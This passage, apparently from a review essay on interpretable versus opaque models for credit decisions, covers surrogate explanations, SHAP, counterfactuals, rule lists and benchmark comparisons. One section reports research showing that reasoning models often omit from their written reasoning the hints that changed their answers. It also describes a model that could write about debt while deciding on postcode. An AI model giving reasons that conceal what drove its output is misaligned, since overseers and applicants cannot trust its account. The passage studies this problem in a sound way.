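Each *y* is 1 if a past borrower defaulted and 0 if not, and the weights add up to 1. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third defaulted, the risk is 0.7. The bank could show an applicant those three cases, but it could show her very little if the weights were spread over thousands of loans. Miftachov and colleagues therefore also calculate the effective number of cases behind each prediction. This number is about 2.8 for the three weights above and would be 1,000 for 1,000 equal weights.

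They also fixed a flaw in earlier networks of this type, which processed new applicants and past borrowers differently. Two people with identical records could get different embeddings, so distances between new and old cases had no clear meaning. In the modified networks, identical records have identical embeddings, and the developer can choose weights that depend only on distance. These networks performed about as well as existing ones on 55 datasets. But each distance still depends on embeddings computed by a large network. An applicant can see which borrowers she was compared with, but if she is a 24-year-old courier, she cannot tell from the formula why her closest match is a 50-year-old dentist. The nearest-neighbour model that compares borrowers on five named features is easier to question, because anyone can recompute the distances.

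### Readable rules with an opaque remainder

Some hybrids use rules for easy cases and an opaque model for hard ones. For example, a bank might refuse anyone with a default in the past year, accept anyone with no late payments and debt below 20% of income, and send all other applications to an ensemble of 500 trees. If the two rules decide 600 of 1,000 applications, those 600 applicants can get a complete explanation, while the other 400 learn only that neither rule applied to them.

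Calling this system 60% transparent would be misleading. The rules decide the clear cases, which few people would dispute, while the ensemble decides the close ones, where applicants have most reason to ask for an explanation. A bank that reports the share of decisions its rules cover should also report the share of refusals, or of complaints, that they cover. If the ensemble made 150 of the bank's 200 refusals, only one in four refused applicants would get a readable reason.

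Other hybrids split every decision into a readable and an opaque part. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, add a curve for each feature to the output of a transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use:

log-odds = constant + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *G*(all features together)

Anyone can look up an applicant's values on the curves, as in an additive model, but *G* is opaque. Suppose the curves add up to −0.4, which favours the applicant, and *G* adds 1.1. The total of 0.7 counts against her, so an explanation that used only the curves would wrongly suggest that the model favoured her. The bank should therefore print the contribution of *G* next to the others, and treat any decision that *G* reverses as unexplained.

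With ordinary training, *G* could make the whole prediction and leave the curves arbitrary, since it has access to every feature. To prevent this, Thielmann and colleagues randomly switch off terms during training. Sometimes only one curve remains, and it has to predict the outcome as well as it can from its own feature. This gives each curve a definite meaning. The curve for debt, for example, shows how risk differs between people with high and low debt. If people with high debt also tend to pay late, the curve includes some of the risk from late payments, so it doesn't show what would happen if one applicant's debt fell and everything else stayed the same.

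### Opaque models with a guarantee

With monotone models, which Rudin counts as only lightly constrained, people can read a guarantee about the model's behavior rather than a part of the model itself. To make its tree ensemble monotone in late payments, the bank can use training software that rejects any question that would give people with more late payments a lower risk, and prevents later questions in the same tree from undoing this. If every tree satisfies the constraint, their sum does too, so an extra late payment can never help an applicant whose other features are unchanged.

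The guarantee covers every decision, but it gives only the direction of an effect. It does not show whether a fourth late payment adds 20 percentage points of risk or none, or why the bank refused a particular person. It also applies only when the other features stay the same, and features seldom change one at a time. Suppose the model also uses the number of months since the last late payment, without any constraint. A customer who pays late today changes both features, and her predicted risk could still fall if the training data contain an odd pattern in the second. Before telling customers that late payments never help them, the bank would have to constrain all the features that a late payment affects, or test what happens when they change together.

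### Written reasoning in language models

A bank could also give an application to a language model and ask for a recommendation with reasons. The model might write several paragraphs that compare income with debt, discuss two late payments and recommend refusal. This text is part of the model's output, and ordinary training does not force it to match the calculation that produced the decision, even though having readable reasons makes the model seem more transparent than any network of concepts or prototypes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the explanation and the calculation as two channels that training does not link. The model may recommend refusal because of the applicant's postcode but write about her debt.

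In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favoured it or an answer key hidden in the question's data. If a model switched to the suggested answer after seeing the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

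The researchers also tried to make explanations more faithful by rewarding a model for correct answers on difficult problems, where careful written reasoning should help. The share of faithful explanations rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Both models date from early 2025 and are far behind those in use at the end of 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The hints were also artificial. But the experiment shows that a fluent, detailed explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

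Sometimes a model needs its written steps, for instance to carry intermediate results through a long calculation, and changing a step can then change the answer. Even in such cases, the text may leave out other influences. A bank can test whether postcode affects a recommendation by submitting the same application with two different postcodes and comparing the results. It submits each version several times because the output can vary between runs. If the recommendations differ and the written reasons never mention the postcode, the reasons are incomplete. This method detects only the influences that someone thinks to test.

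### A language model built around concepts

Some developers build readable parts into the language model itself. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes one such design, CB-LLM, which combines named concepts with an unnamed side channel trained to contain as little information as possible about those concepts. In another design, the Backpack model, each word has a fixed set of sense vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent its possible meanings. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors. A person can study a word's sense vectors in advance, but an ordinary transformer still sets their weights in each sentence.

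The largest attempt is Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters that the company Guide Labs presents in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A transformer first processes the text in the usual way and produces a hidden state, the long list of numbers from which a language model normally predicts a word. Steerling splits this list into three parts that add up to it exactly:

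hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The last step of the calculation is linear, so each possible word's score is also a sum of three contributions. If the model writes "refuse", a reader can see exactly how much each concept added to that word's score.

Steerling has about 33,000 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones. To produce the named concepts, the developers had a language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the entire training text. Steerling then learned to predict these labels along with the words. In its final form, it uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each word, so that the list of contributions is short enough to look through.

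All of the prediction passes through the three parts, but only the named concepts have labels that a person wrote or checked, or that a language model supplied. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for about 88% of the size of the contributions. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, which the developers trained to absorb whatever the named ones leave out, so it does not show how much of a prediction a person can read. The developers note that removing the remainder would raise the figure to 100% without making the model any easier to understand. They kept the remainder because the model performed much worse without it.

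The evidence that the labels are accurate is indirect. People who saw the words most typical of a concept rated the fit of its automatic label 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people. That shows the labels suit the words in the training text. To test whether they also suit what Steerling computes, Guide Labs had a language model rate how well they matched the words each concept makes more likely, and the result was 3.77 out of 5. Neither test rules out leakage, where a concept encodes information that its label omits. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution to a word would be numerically exact, but the label would not show that gender was part of it.

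Editing the concepts is a stricter test of whether they have the effects their labels describe. The developers added a concept to the hidden state while the model was writing, and another language model rated from 0 to 2 how strongly the concept appeared in the text. In an early version, the average was 1.07, and about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the edit was. After the developers trained the model to respond to such edits, the average rose to 1.25, and the text scored 1.06 for fluency on the same scale. By comparison, the early version scored 1.59 for fluency when it was asked for the concept in words. A user can therefore steer the model through its concepts, but not yet precisely.

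The loss in performance depends on the version. On seven benchmarks, the basic model averages 51.6%, above Llama 2 at 48.2% and well below OLMo 2 at 67.3%. The six models in that comparison average 57.8%, but they all used between two and sixteen times as much computing power. The instruction-following version, which is the one a bank would use, averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, against 45.4% for five comparable models. Instruction training also raised the measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which should be low, from 1.5 to 2.9, although the paper's text calls this a decrease.

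For a loan decision, the main limit is that the readable sum comes only at the end. It can show that the concept "unpaid debt" raised the score of the word "refuse", but the transformer determines how active that concept is, and its calculations are as hard to follow as those in any other language model. Guide Labs says it does not claim that the whole model is understandable. A 300-word recommendation also has about 300 such sums, and the influence of a postcode could be divided among all of them, with only a small part in each.

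### Networks with few connections

A different approach is to try to make the inside of the transformer readable. In an ordinary network, each node receives signals from thousands of others, and most nodes respond to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the connections were zero, so each node had only a few inputs. They gave the models simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in computer code, and removed every node that a task didn't need, which left a circuit small enough to draw.

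In the circuit for quotation marks, some nodes detect that a quotation has opened, another distinguishes single from double marks, and a later step copies the right kind to the end. The researchers could follow this path connection by connection. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar overall performance. The researchers had not specified which concepts the network should use, so people labelled the nodes afterwards by studying what each one did. These labels can be wrong, but people can check them directly by removing a node and observing the result.

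The readable part is a circuit for one narrow task, and the rest of the network stays unexplained. For a given size, fewer connections also made the models less capable. Larger models improved the balance between capability and readability, but the researchers could not yet keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections, while Steerling has billions of parameters. Deciding on a loan from a written application is also far more complex than matching quotation marks, and a circuit for it might be too large to follow even if every connection had a clear meaning.

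## What can an explanation added afterwards tell us about an opaque model?

Nobody can follow the 3,000 questions behind a single decision by the bank's tree ensemble, but the bank can run the ensemble on any application, real or invented, and record the score. Three well-known post-hoc methods, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanation, rely on such runs. They provide different information about a model, and the differences are easiest to see in models small enough to check by hand.

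Suppose that A is 1 if an applicant has recently missed payments, B is 1 if she has high debt, and each is otherwise 0. Two invented models turn these features into a risk score:

*f* = 10A + 10B + 20AB

*g* = 20A + 20B

| Applicant has | Score from *f* | Score from *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments only | 10 | 20 |
| High debt only | 10 | 20 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |

The bank refuses anyone who scores 15 or more. An applicant with both problems scores 40 under either model, so the bank refuses her whichever one it uses. In *g*, her score is the sum of the points for each problem, while in *f*, half of it comes from having the two together.

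### Local surrogates

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a small readable model, called a surrogate, to an opaque model's behaviour around one case. LIME creates thousands of altered versions of the case and runs the opaque model on each. It weights each version by e^(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the version's distance from the original and *σ* is chosen by the developer, so that close versions count most. It then fits the surrogate, a weighted sum of a few features, to the opaque model's scores. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

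LIME can try only four versions of the applicant with both problems. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum for *f* is −5 + 20A + 20B. This gives her 35 instead of 40, because no weighted sum can match all four scores. If the version with neither problem gets no weight, the best fit becomes −20 + 30A + 30B, which matches the other three exactly. For *g*, the result is 20A + 20B either way. LIME's figure for debt in *f* is therefore 20 or 30, depending on how wide a neighbourhood the developer chose. The sum from the narrower neighbourhood correctly predicts that her score would fall by 30 if she cleared her debt, but it would give someone with neither problem a score of −20.

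A rough surrogate can still expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, which was right on 94% of new messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. LIME's approximate weights were enough to show that the classifier would fail on messages from other sources.

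LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the features chosen for the explanation. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", a surrogate that works with patches of the picture cannot explain why, because the label depends on the tone of the whole picture.

### Shapley values

SHAP divides a prediction among the features so that the shares add up exactly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule from game theory, where Shapley values share out a payoff among players who earned it together. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. The attribution of feature *i* is the sum, over every group *S* of the other features, of

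|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of features, |*S*| is the number in the group *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

With two features, each fraction is one half. In *f*, missed payments add 10 if they come first and 30 if they come after debt, so their attribution is 20. In *g*, they add 20 in either position, so their attribution is also 20. The same calculation holds for debt, so each feature has an attribution of 20 in both models.

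Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up feature contributions, only Shapley values have all of three properties. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model raises that feature's contribution or leaves it the same. For a weighted sum of independent features, each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the average, as in the earlier comparison of a loan applicant with the average one.

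Most real models need a value for every feature, so it isn't obvious what "absent" means. A common solution is to fill the gaps with values from other people's records and average the results, which can produce a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The alternative is to average only over people who share the applicant's known values, but this can credit a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods agree only when the features are independent. The number of groups of features also doubles with every extra feature and passes a million at 20, so general-purpose programs usually estimate each feature's credit from a sample of groups.

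### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have altered the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who is told that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Wachter and colleagues wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it or change their situation without needing to know the model's internal logic. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but a decision usually has several counterfactuals, and they think a varied set is often more helpful than the single closest one.

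This method distinguishes between the two models, which SHAP could not do. Under *f*, the refused applicant would get the loan if she cleared her debt, because her score would fall to 10. Under *g*, clearing her debt would lower her score only to 20, so she would have to solve both problems to get the loan. From the SHAP values alone, 20 and 20, she cannot tell which case applies to her.

With these two features and a baseline of zero, the attribution of missed payments is 20 plus half the difference between the score for missed payments alone and the score for debt alone. From equal attributions she can therefore infer that each problem alone would give the same score, but not whether that score is 10, 20 or something else. The explanation is accurate for both models but doesn't include the fact she needs.

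Counterfactuals depend on their own assumptions. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists several, including that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, and that the model is stable over time and monotonic. An applicant who takes a new job to reach £45,000 also resets her years in the job. If the bank retrains the model next month, £45,000 may no longer be enough. And if the model is not monotonic, she could earn £50,000 and still be refused. The original statement remains true, but only for that version of the model and an application in which nothing else changes.

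### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that an explanation added afterwards must sometimes be wrong about the opaque model. If it were completely faithful, it would equal the model, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Since users don't know which cases it gets wrong, they cannot trust it for any of them, and so they cannot trust the model either.

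If a readable surrogate, such as a five-line points table, reproduced every decision of a bank's opaque ensemble, the bank would have no reason to keep the ensemble. But a counterfactual explanation concerns only one decision. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan if her debt had been 26% of her income and everything else had been the same. The bank can check this by running the ensemble once. If the result confirms it, the explanation is completely accurate, but it can't replace the ensemble because it doesn't cover anyone else's application. An exact Shapley value is also a correct answer to a narrow question, although few applicants would think of asking it. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful without describing the whole model, so they ask only for faithfulness near one case.

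The surrogate's disagreement with the ensemble on 10% of applicants is also less damaging if the bank can identify those applicants. The bank has both models' decisions for every applicant, so it can withhold the surrogate's explanation wherever they differ. With 1,000 applicants, about 100 would get no explanation from the surrogate.

But a surrogate can match a model's decisions for different reasons, and Rudin's case is stronger here. She imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended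 on race. She proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions", which is a good name for what surrogates provide. A counterfactual avoids the problem because it comes from changing the input to the model itself. Anyone who can run the model can change only the recorded race and see whether the score changes.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) adds that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP result is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. That person may still be able to use the result to find a factual error, such as a debt they have already repaid, but the bank has to rerun the model to find out whether the error affected the decision.

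*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin that science relies on simplified models, and that a simplification can be informative if its users know where it departs from the truth. It adds that transparent models are simplifications too, since they leave out much of the world. This comparison is weaker for a loan decision, because a points score determines the outcome even if it describes borrowers crudely, so reading it reveals the actual grounds for a refusal. A simplified account of the ensemble may give grounds that played no part in the decision. The paper's argument also requires users to know where the explanation departs from the model, which a refused applicant usually has no way to find out.

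Models that are supposed to explain themselves need testing too. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes that many designs presented as inherently interpretable later turned out to give unfaithful explanations. One example is attention, the weights that some neural networks place on different parts of their input, and concept scores that leak information are a similar case.

An explanation can be completely faithful to a model and still be false about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this remains possible however accurate the model is. A completely faithful explanation of the pneumonia networks would probably have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. That would have been correct about the networks but dangerous as a guide to treating patients.

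### Why methods disagree

Developers often run several explanation methods on one prediction and get different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements. One described a loan refusal for which one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

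The researchers then compared six methods on several models. For a neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk labels from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with more features, and at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.90.

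Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they often compute different things. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices such as what counts as absent, which baseline to compare with and how large a neighbourhood to examine. In the logistic regression worked through earlier, a method that reports weights would rank debt last of the three features, and one that reports contributions would rank it second. For *f*, SHAP gives debt 20 and a narrow version of LIME gives it 30.

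An explanation can also depend on how a feature is recorded. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a tree ensemble on census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000. He then kept the ensemble the same and rounded everyone's age to the midpoint of a band, using three, five or ten bands, and explained the same 120 predictions each time. Only 0.8–5.8% of the predicted classes changed. But for 45–94% of people, depending on the bands, the predicted class stayed the same while SHAP's attribution for age moved by more than it normally would between reruns with unrounded ages. The ranking of the features hardly changed, which suggests that rankings are safer to report than exact amounts.

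SHAP was working correctly here. Patel proved that its new results were exactly those for the same ensemble when the ages of both the person and the comparison group were rounded. LIME's attribution for age changed by more than its random variation under only two of the six ways of rounding, but LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when he reran it.

Practitioners have no agreed way to decide between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues asked roughly two dozen practitioners how they decide, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing. Researchers have proposed numerical scores for explanation quality, but some are unreliable. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether each score rated the intact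 version higher. Faithfulness correlation, which tests whether replacing features with their averages changes predictions as the attributions imply, did so 98% of the time. Two other scores, which give higher ratings to explanations that concentrate on few features, rated the damaged version higher about two thirds of the time.

### What an explanation rules out

An applicant who reads an explanation usually wants to draw a conclusion about another case, such as her own application next year. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, first posted in 2025) examines when such conclusions are safe. It starts from what the recipient already knows, for instance that the lender uses a decision tree and gave her a certain score. An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other applicants that this knowledge left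 possible.

SHAP explanations provably rule out nothing if the decision tree can be arbitrarily deep. A person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its predictions for cases that share at least one exact feature value with hers. A deep enough tree can therefore isolate every other applicant in a tiny region that shares no feature value with her, and give them any scores without changing her explanation. The same is true of additive models with arbitrarily complicated curves, and no finite number of explanations solves the problem. But SHAP becomes informative if the person receiving the explanation knows a limit on the tree's depth.

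An ordinary counterfactual is just as uninformative for arbitrarily complex models, because it shows the decision at only one other point. The closest possible counterfactual is informative for any model, because it guarantees that every application nearer to hers than the counterfactual would get the same decision she did. Search programs generally don't provide this guarantee, and the result Artelt and colleagues proved makes a fast way of providing it for tree ensembles unlikely.

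These results are about certainty and assume continuous features. Real applicants often share values, such as having no missed payments, and a person may reasonably expect a lender's model not to be wildly irregular. Günther and colleagues say that explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding bugs. However, their standard for an informative explanation is low. An ensemble of 500 six-level trees can be rewritten as a single tree with at most 3,000 levels, so its depth is limited, but the limit may be so high that an explanation rules out almost nothing of interest.

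They suggest adding information about the model's complexity or stability to explanations. For a tree ensemble, the bank can do this exactly for one feature at a time. The score can change only at the thresholds in the trees' questions, so the bank can test each threshold and one debt level between each neighbouring pair. It could then tell the applicant that every debt level up to 26% would have got her the loan, if nothing else changed. This would help her plan much more than a single successful example.

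### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

If explanations describe how a model uses its features, they should be enough to reconstruct its predictions. Selbæk and Hammer tested this on 13 real datasets with four kinds of opaque model. For SHAP, they divided each feature's values into bands and averaged the attributions in each band, which gave one curve per feature. They then added up the curves to predict new cases. They fitted only the overall level, so that a good result would have to come from the explanations.

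They compared the rebuilt predictors both with the real outcomes and with the opaque models' own outputs. For the outcomes they used AUC, where 0.917 means that a model ranks the positive case above the negative one in about 92 of 100 random pairs, and guessing gives 0.5. For the match with the opaque model they used *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a predictor no better than always giving the average output. The AUC figures cover the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes:

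| Predictor | AUC for real outcomes | *R*² against the opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | 0.917 | 1, by definition |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 | not reported |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.798 |
| Weighted sum fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 | not reported |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 0.540 |

The SHAP explanations contained real information about the models. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values within each curve, the *R*² fell from 0.798 to −0.416, which is worse than always predicting the average. The rebuilt predictor also did nearly as well as an additive model trained directly on the outcomes.

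The *R*² is more relevant to faithfulness than the AUC, and it shows that the explanations missed about a fifth of the variation in the opaque models' outputs. Their AUC of 0.895 is about 98% of the opaque models' 0.917, but that is not evidence that they were 98% faithful. The weighted sum reached 0.883 without using the opaque models at all, so a predictor can come close to their AUC without describing how they work.

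AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the four types of applicant in the small example are equally common, and someone rebuilds *f* from its SHAP values. The attribution for missed payments is 20 if the applicant also has high debt and 10 if she doesn't, so the curve averages these to 15. The rebuilt scores are 30 for both problems, 15 for either one and 0 for neither. They put applicants in the same order as *f* does, so the AUC is identical whatever the borrowers go on to do, and *R*² is fairly high at 0.83. Yet at a cut-off of 15, the rebuilt predictor refuses everyone with a single problem, while *f* approves them all.

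Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin's view, because a bank could keep the more accurate opaque model and lose little of what an additive model would have shown. This may be true of overall patterns, but the test averages over many cases, so it cannot show that any one applicant's explanation is accurate. Most of what the rebuilt predictors leave out is interactions between features, which Selbæk and Hammer also regard as the source of the opaque models' remaining advantage. Additive explanations are therefore likely to be least accurate for the applicants whose results depend most on these interactions. A bank could look for these applicants by comparing the rebuilt score with the ensemble's score on every application, and give them a counterfactual that it has checked on the ensemble.

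## Does a transparent model have to be less accurate?

Whether transparency reduces accuracy has to be measured for each problem. A bank that replaces its tree ensemble with a points score might expect to make more wrong decisions. Every points score is also a tree ensemble, so the best possible ensemble fits the bank's past loans at least as well as the best points score does. But the bank has to predict what new applicants will do, and a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the old data that will not recur. Limiting a model's form can therefore make it more accurate, as it did for the trees with four levels of questions that beat trees with up to 20.

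### Rudin's case against the trade-off

When DARPA announced its explainable AI programme in 2016, it used a chart that showed more accurate methods as harder to explain. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on any data and that its axes had no units. She also doubts that a fair version could be drawn, since comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 is a poor way to judge what transparent models can do now.

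Rudin limits her claim to well-prepared tables of meaningful features. On such data, she argues, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well, and tuning one method can matter more than choosing between two. She suspects that published comparisons exaggerate the differences, because reviewers often reject papers that report small gains and researchers put less effort into tuning the methods they want to beat. In 2018 FICO held a competition that required entrants to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the data, and an additive model she had worked on won a prize.

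She also argues that readability can improve accuracy, because people who understand a model's results can see what is wrong with the data. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using free-text trouble tickets, manhole inspections and accounting records for cables that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Performance improved significantly when the team interpreted the results, corrected the data and retrained the models. The most accurate models they found were sparse ones with meaningful features.

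The New York case is one project, described by someone who took part in it. It shows that work on the data can matter more than the choice of algorithm, but not that the final model has to be readable. A bank could use a readable model to repair its data and then train an opaque model on the repaired data, and the opaque model might be more accurate still.

### Three rules against COMPAS

The best-known comparison is between COMPAS and the short rule lists that CORELS produces. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) tested both on 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. The researchers divided the people into ten groups, learned a list from nine of them, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. Seven of the ten lists were essentially the same. They predicted a new charge within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people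 aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. The other three lists had an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25. Rudin prints nearly the same list as the seven, but with an age range of 21 to 23 in the second rule. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge.

| | Inputs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over the ten tests |
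|---|---|---|---|
| CORELS | Age, sex, prior offences | 66.5% | 1.8 points |
| COMPAS | More than 130, by Rudin's count | 66.0% | 1.9 points |

The difference of half a percentage point is three or four people in a test group of about 690, so the two methods are tied. Neither is very accurate. About 46% of the people faced a new charge, so predicting no new charge for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

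The result is good evidence that COMPAS gained nothing from its many inputs on this task. It is weaker evidence about transparent and opaque models in general, because experts designed COMPAS without a learning algorithm and CORELS had the advantage of learning from data on people in the same county. However, the paper also reports that its rule lists were competitive with several other machine-learning methods.

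A long list of inputs can also make a model less accurate in use. Rudin notes that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS surveys and have sometimes determined bail decisions. If staff enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 items will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three items. Most of these mistakes would not change the prediction, but testing the model on clean records won't reveal the errors that do.

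### The Rashomon set

Rudin offers a general reason why accurate transparent models might exist in many fields. It relies on the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set contains every model *f* for which

error of *f* ≤ lowest error + *ε*

where *ε* is a small margin that somebody has to choose. If the best model of loan defaults is wrong about 20% of applicants and *ε* is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong about 21% or fewer.

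Because a bank has a limited number of past loans and default is partly a matter of luck, many different models may predict default almost equally well. Rudin thinks this happens often, since very different methods, such as neural networks and tree ensembles, frequently predict about equally well on the same data. If there are many such models and their predictions vary, some of them are probably close to a simple model, which would then be about as accurate. The bank's credit experts could even choose, from several accurate models, the one that makes most sense to them.

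The argument can fail because even a large set of models may not include a simple one. If the bank trained its ensemble of 500 trees a thousand times with different random seeds, it would have a thousand models of nearly equal accuracy, none of them readable. Rudin therefore requires that the set be large and that its models make varied predictions. The argument can also fail because the set is small, which is likely if the outcome follows a complicated pattern with little randomness and the bank has plenty of data to learn it from.

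Even if the set contains a simple model, finding it can be a very hard computing problem, as Rudin acknowledges. Whether a simple model qualifies also depends on the choice of *ε*. With a margin of five points, one is much more likely to qualify, but the bank may give up five points of accuracy by using it. The set depends on the best model available, too. Rudin measures from the accuracy of boosted trees, so a simple model may drop out of the set if a more accurate kind of model is developed.

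### Near ties

In the largest recent comparison of transparent models, Billa and colleagues ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They included no opaque models, so their results do not show how much accuracy a bank would lose by choosing a transparent model, but they do show that the choice of transparent model matters. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were consistently the best. On the 79 with yes-or-no outcomes, no method was reliably ahead, and the characteristics of a dataset did not help to predict which would do best. A study that compares an opaque model with a single transparent one may therefore overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing transparency.

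A direct comparison from September 2026 found almost no loss of accuracy from using a transparent model. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* used answers from 442,067 people in an American health survey to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. The ten models included an explainable boosting machine, CatBoost (a boosted tree ensemble) and TabICL, a tabular foundation model. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks trained on a great many tables, and they can make predictions for a new one from its labelled cases without further training.

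The measure was AUC, which reflects how well a model ranks people by risk. The researchers trained each model five times on different splits of the data:

| Model | AUC with 39 features | AUC with 37 features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

The two features missing from the last column are an earlier diagnosis of angina or heart disease and a chest scan. People often get the diagnosis or the scan because of a heart attack, so these features partly reveal the outcome being predicted. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, around 50 times the 0.0010 gap between the explainable boosting machine and TabICL. The researchers had decided in advance to treat gaps within 0.005 as unimportant. The explainable boosting machine scored 88,413 people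 in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed over 19 minutes.

This is strong evidence from a very large sample, but it covers only one survey and one outcome. Also, newer foundation models have since overtaken the two in the study, TabICL and TabPFN v2.

### Where opaque models win

Benchmarks that cover many datasets favour opaque models. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, because most of the others were duplicates, had faults or did not represent a real prediction task. They ran sixteen models on these, most of them with up to 201 settings, and rated them by Elo, the system best known from chess. A random forest with default settings gets 1,000 points, and a model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about ten datasets for every one it loses.

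The explainable boosting machine scored 1,292, and the best model, a neural network called RealMLP, scored 1,569. That lead implies that RealMLP would beat the explainable boosting machine about 83% of the time. Linear models scored 919. Tuning mattered a great deal, as Rudin had said it would. With default settings, RealMLP scored 1,246, below the tuned explainable boosting machine.

By late 2026 the leading models no longer needed tuning. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce a later version of the same ranking with 99 entries. The best two are foundation models with default settings:

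| Model | Elo, all 51 datasets | Improvability, 38 classification datasets | Improvability, 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
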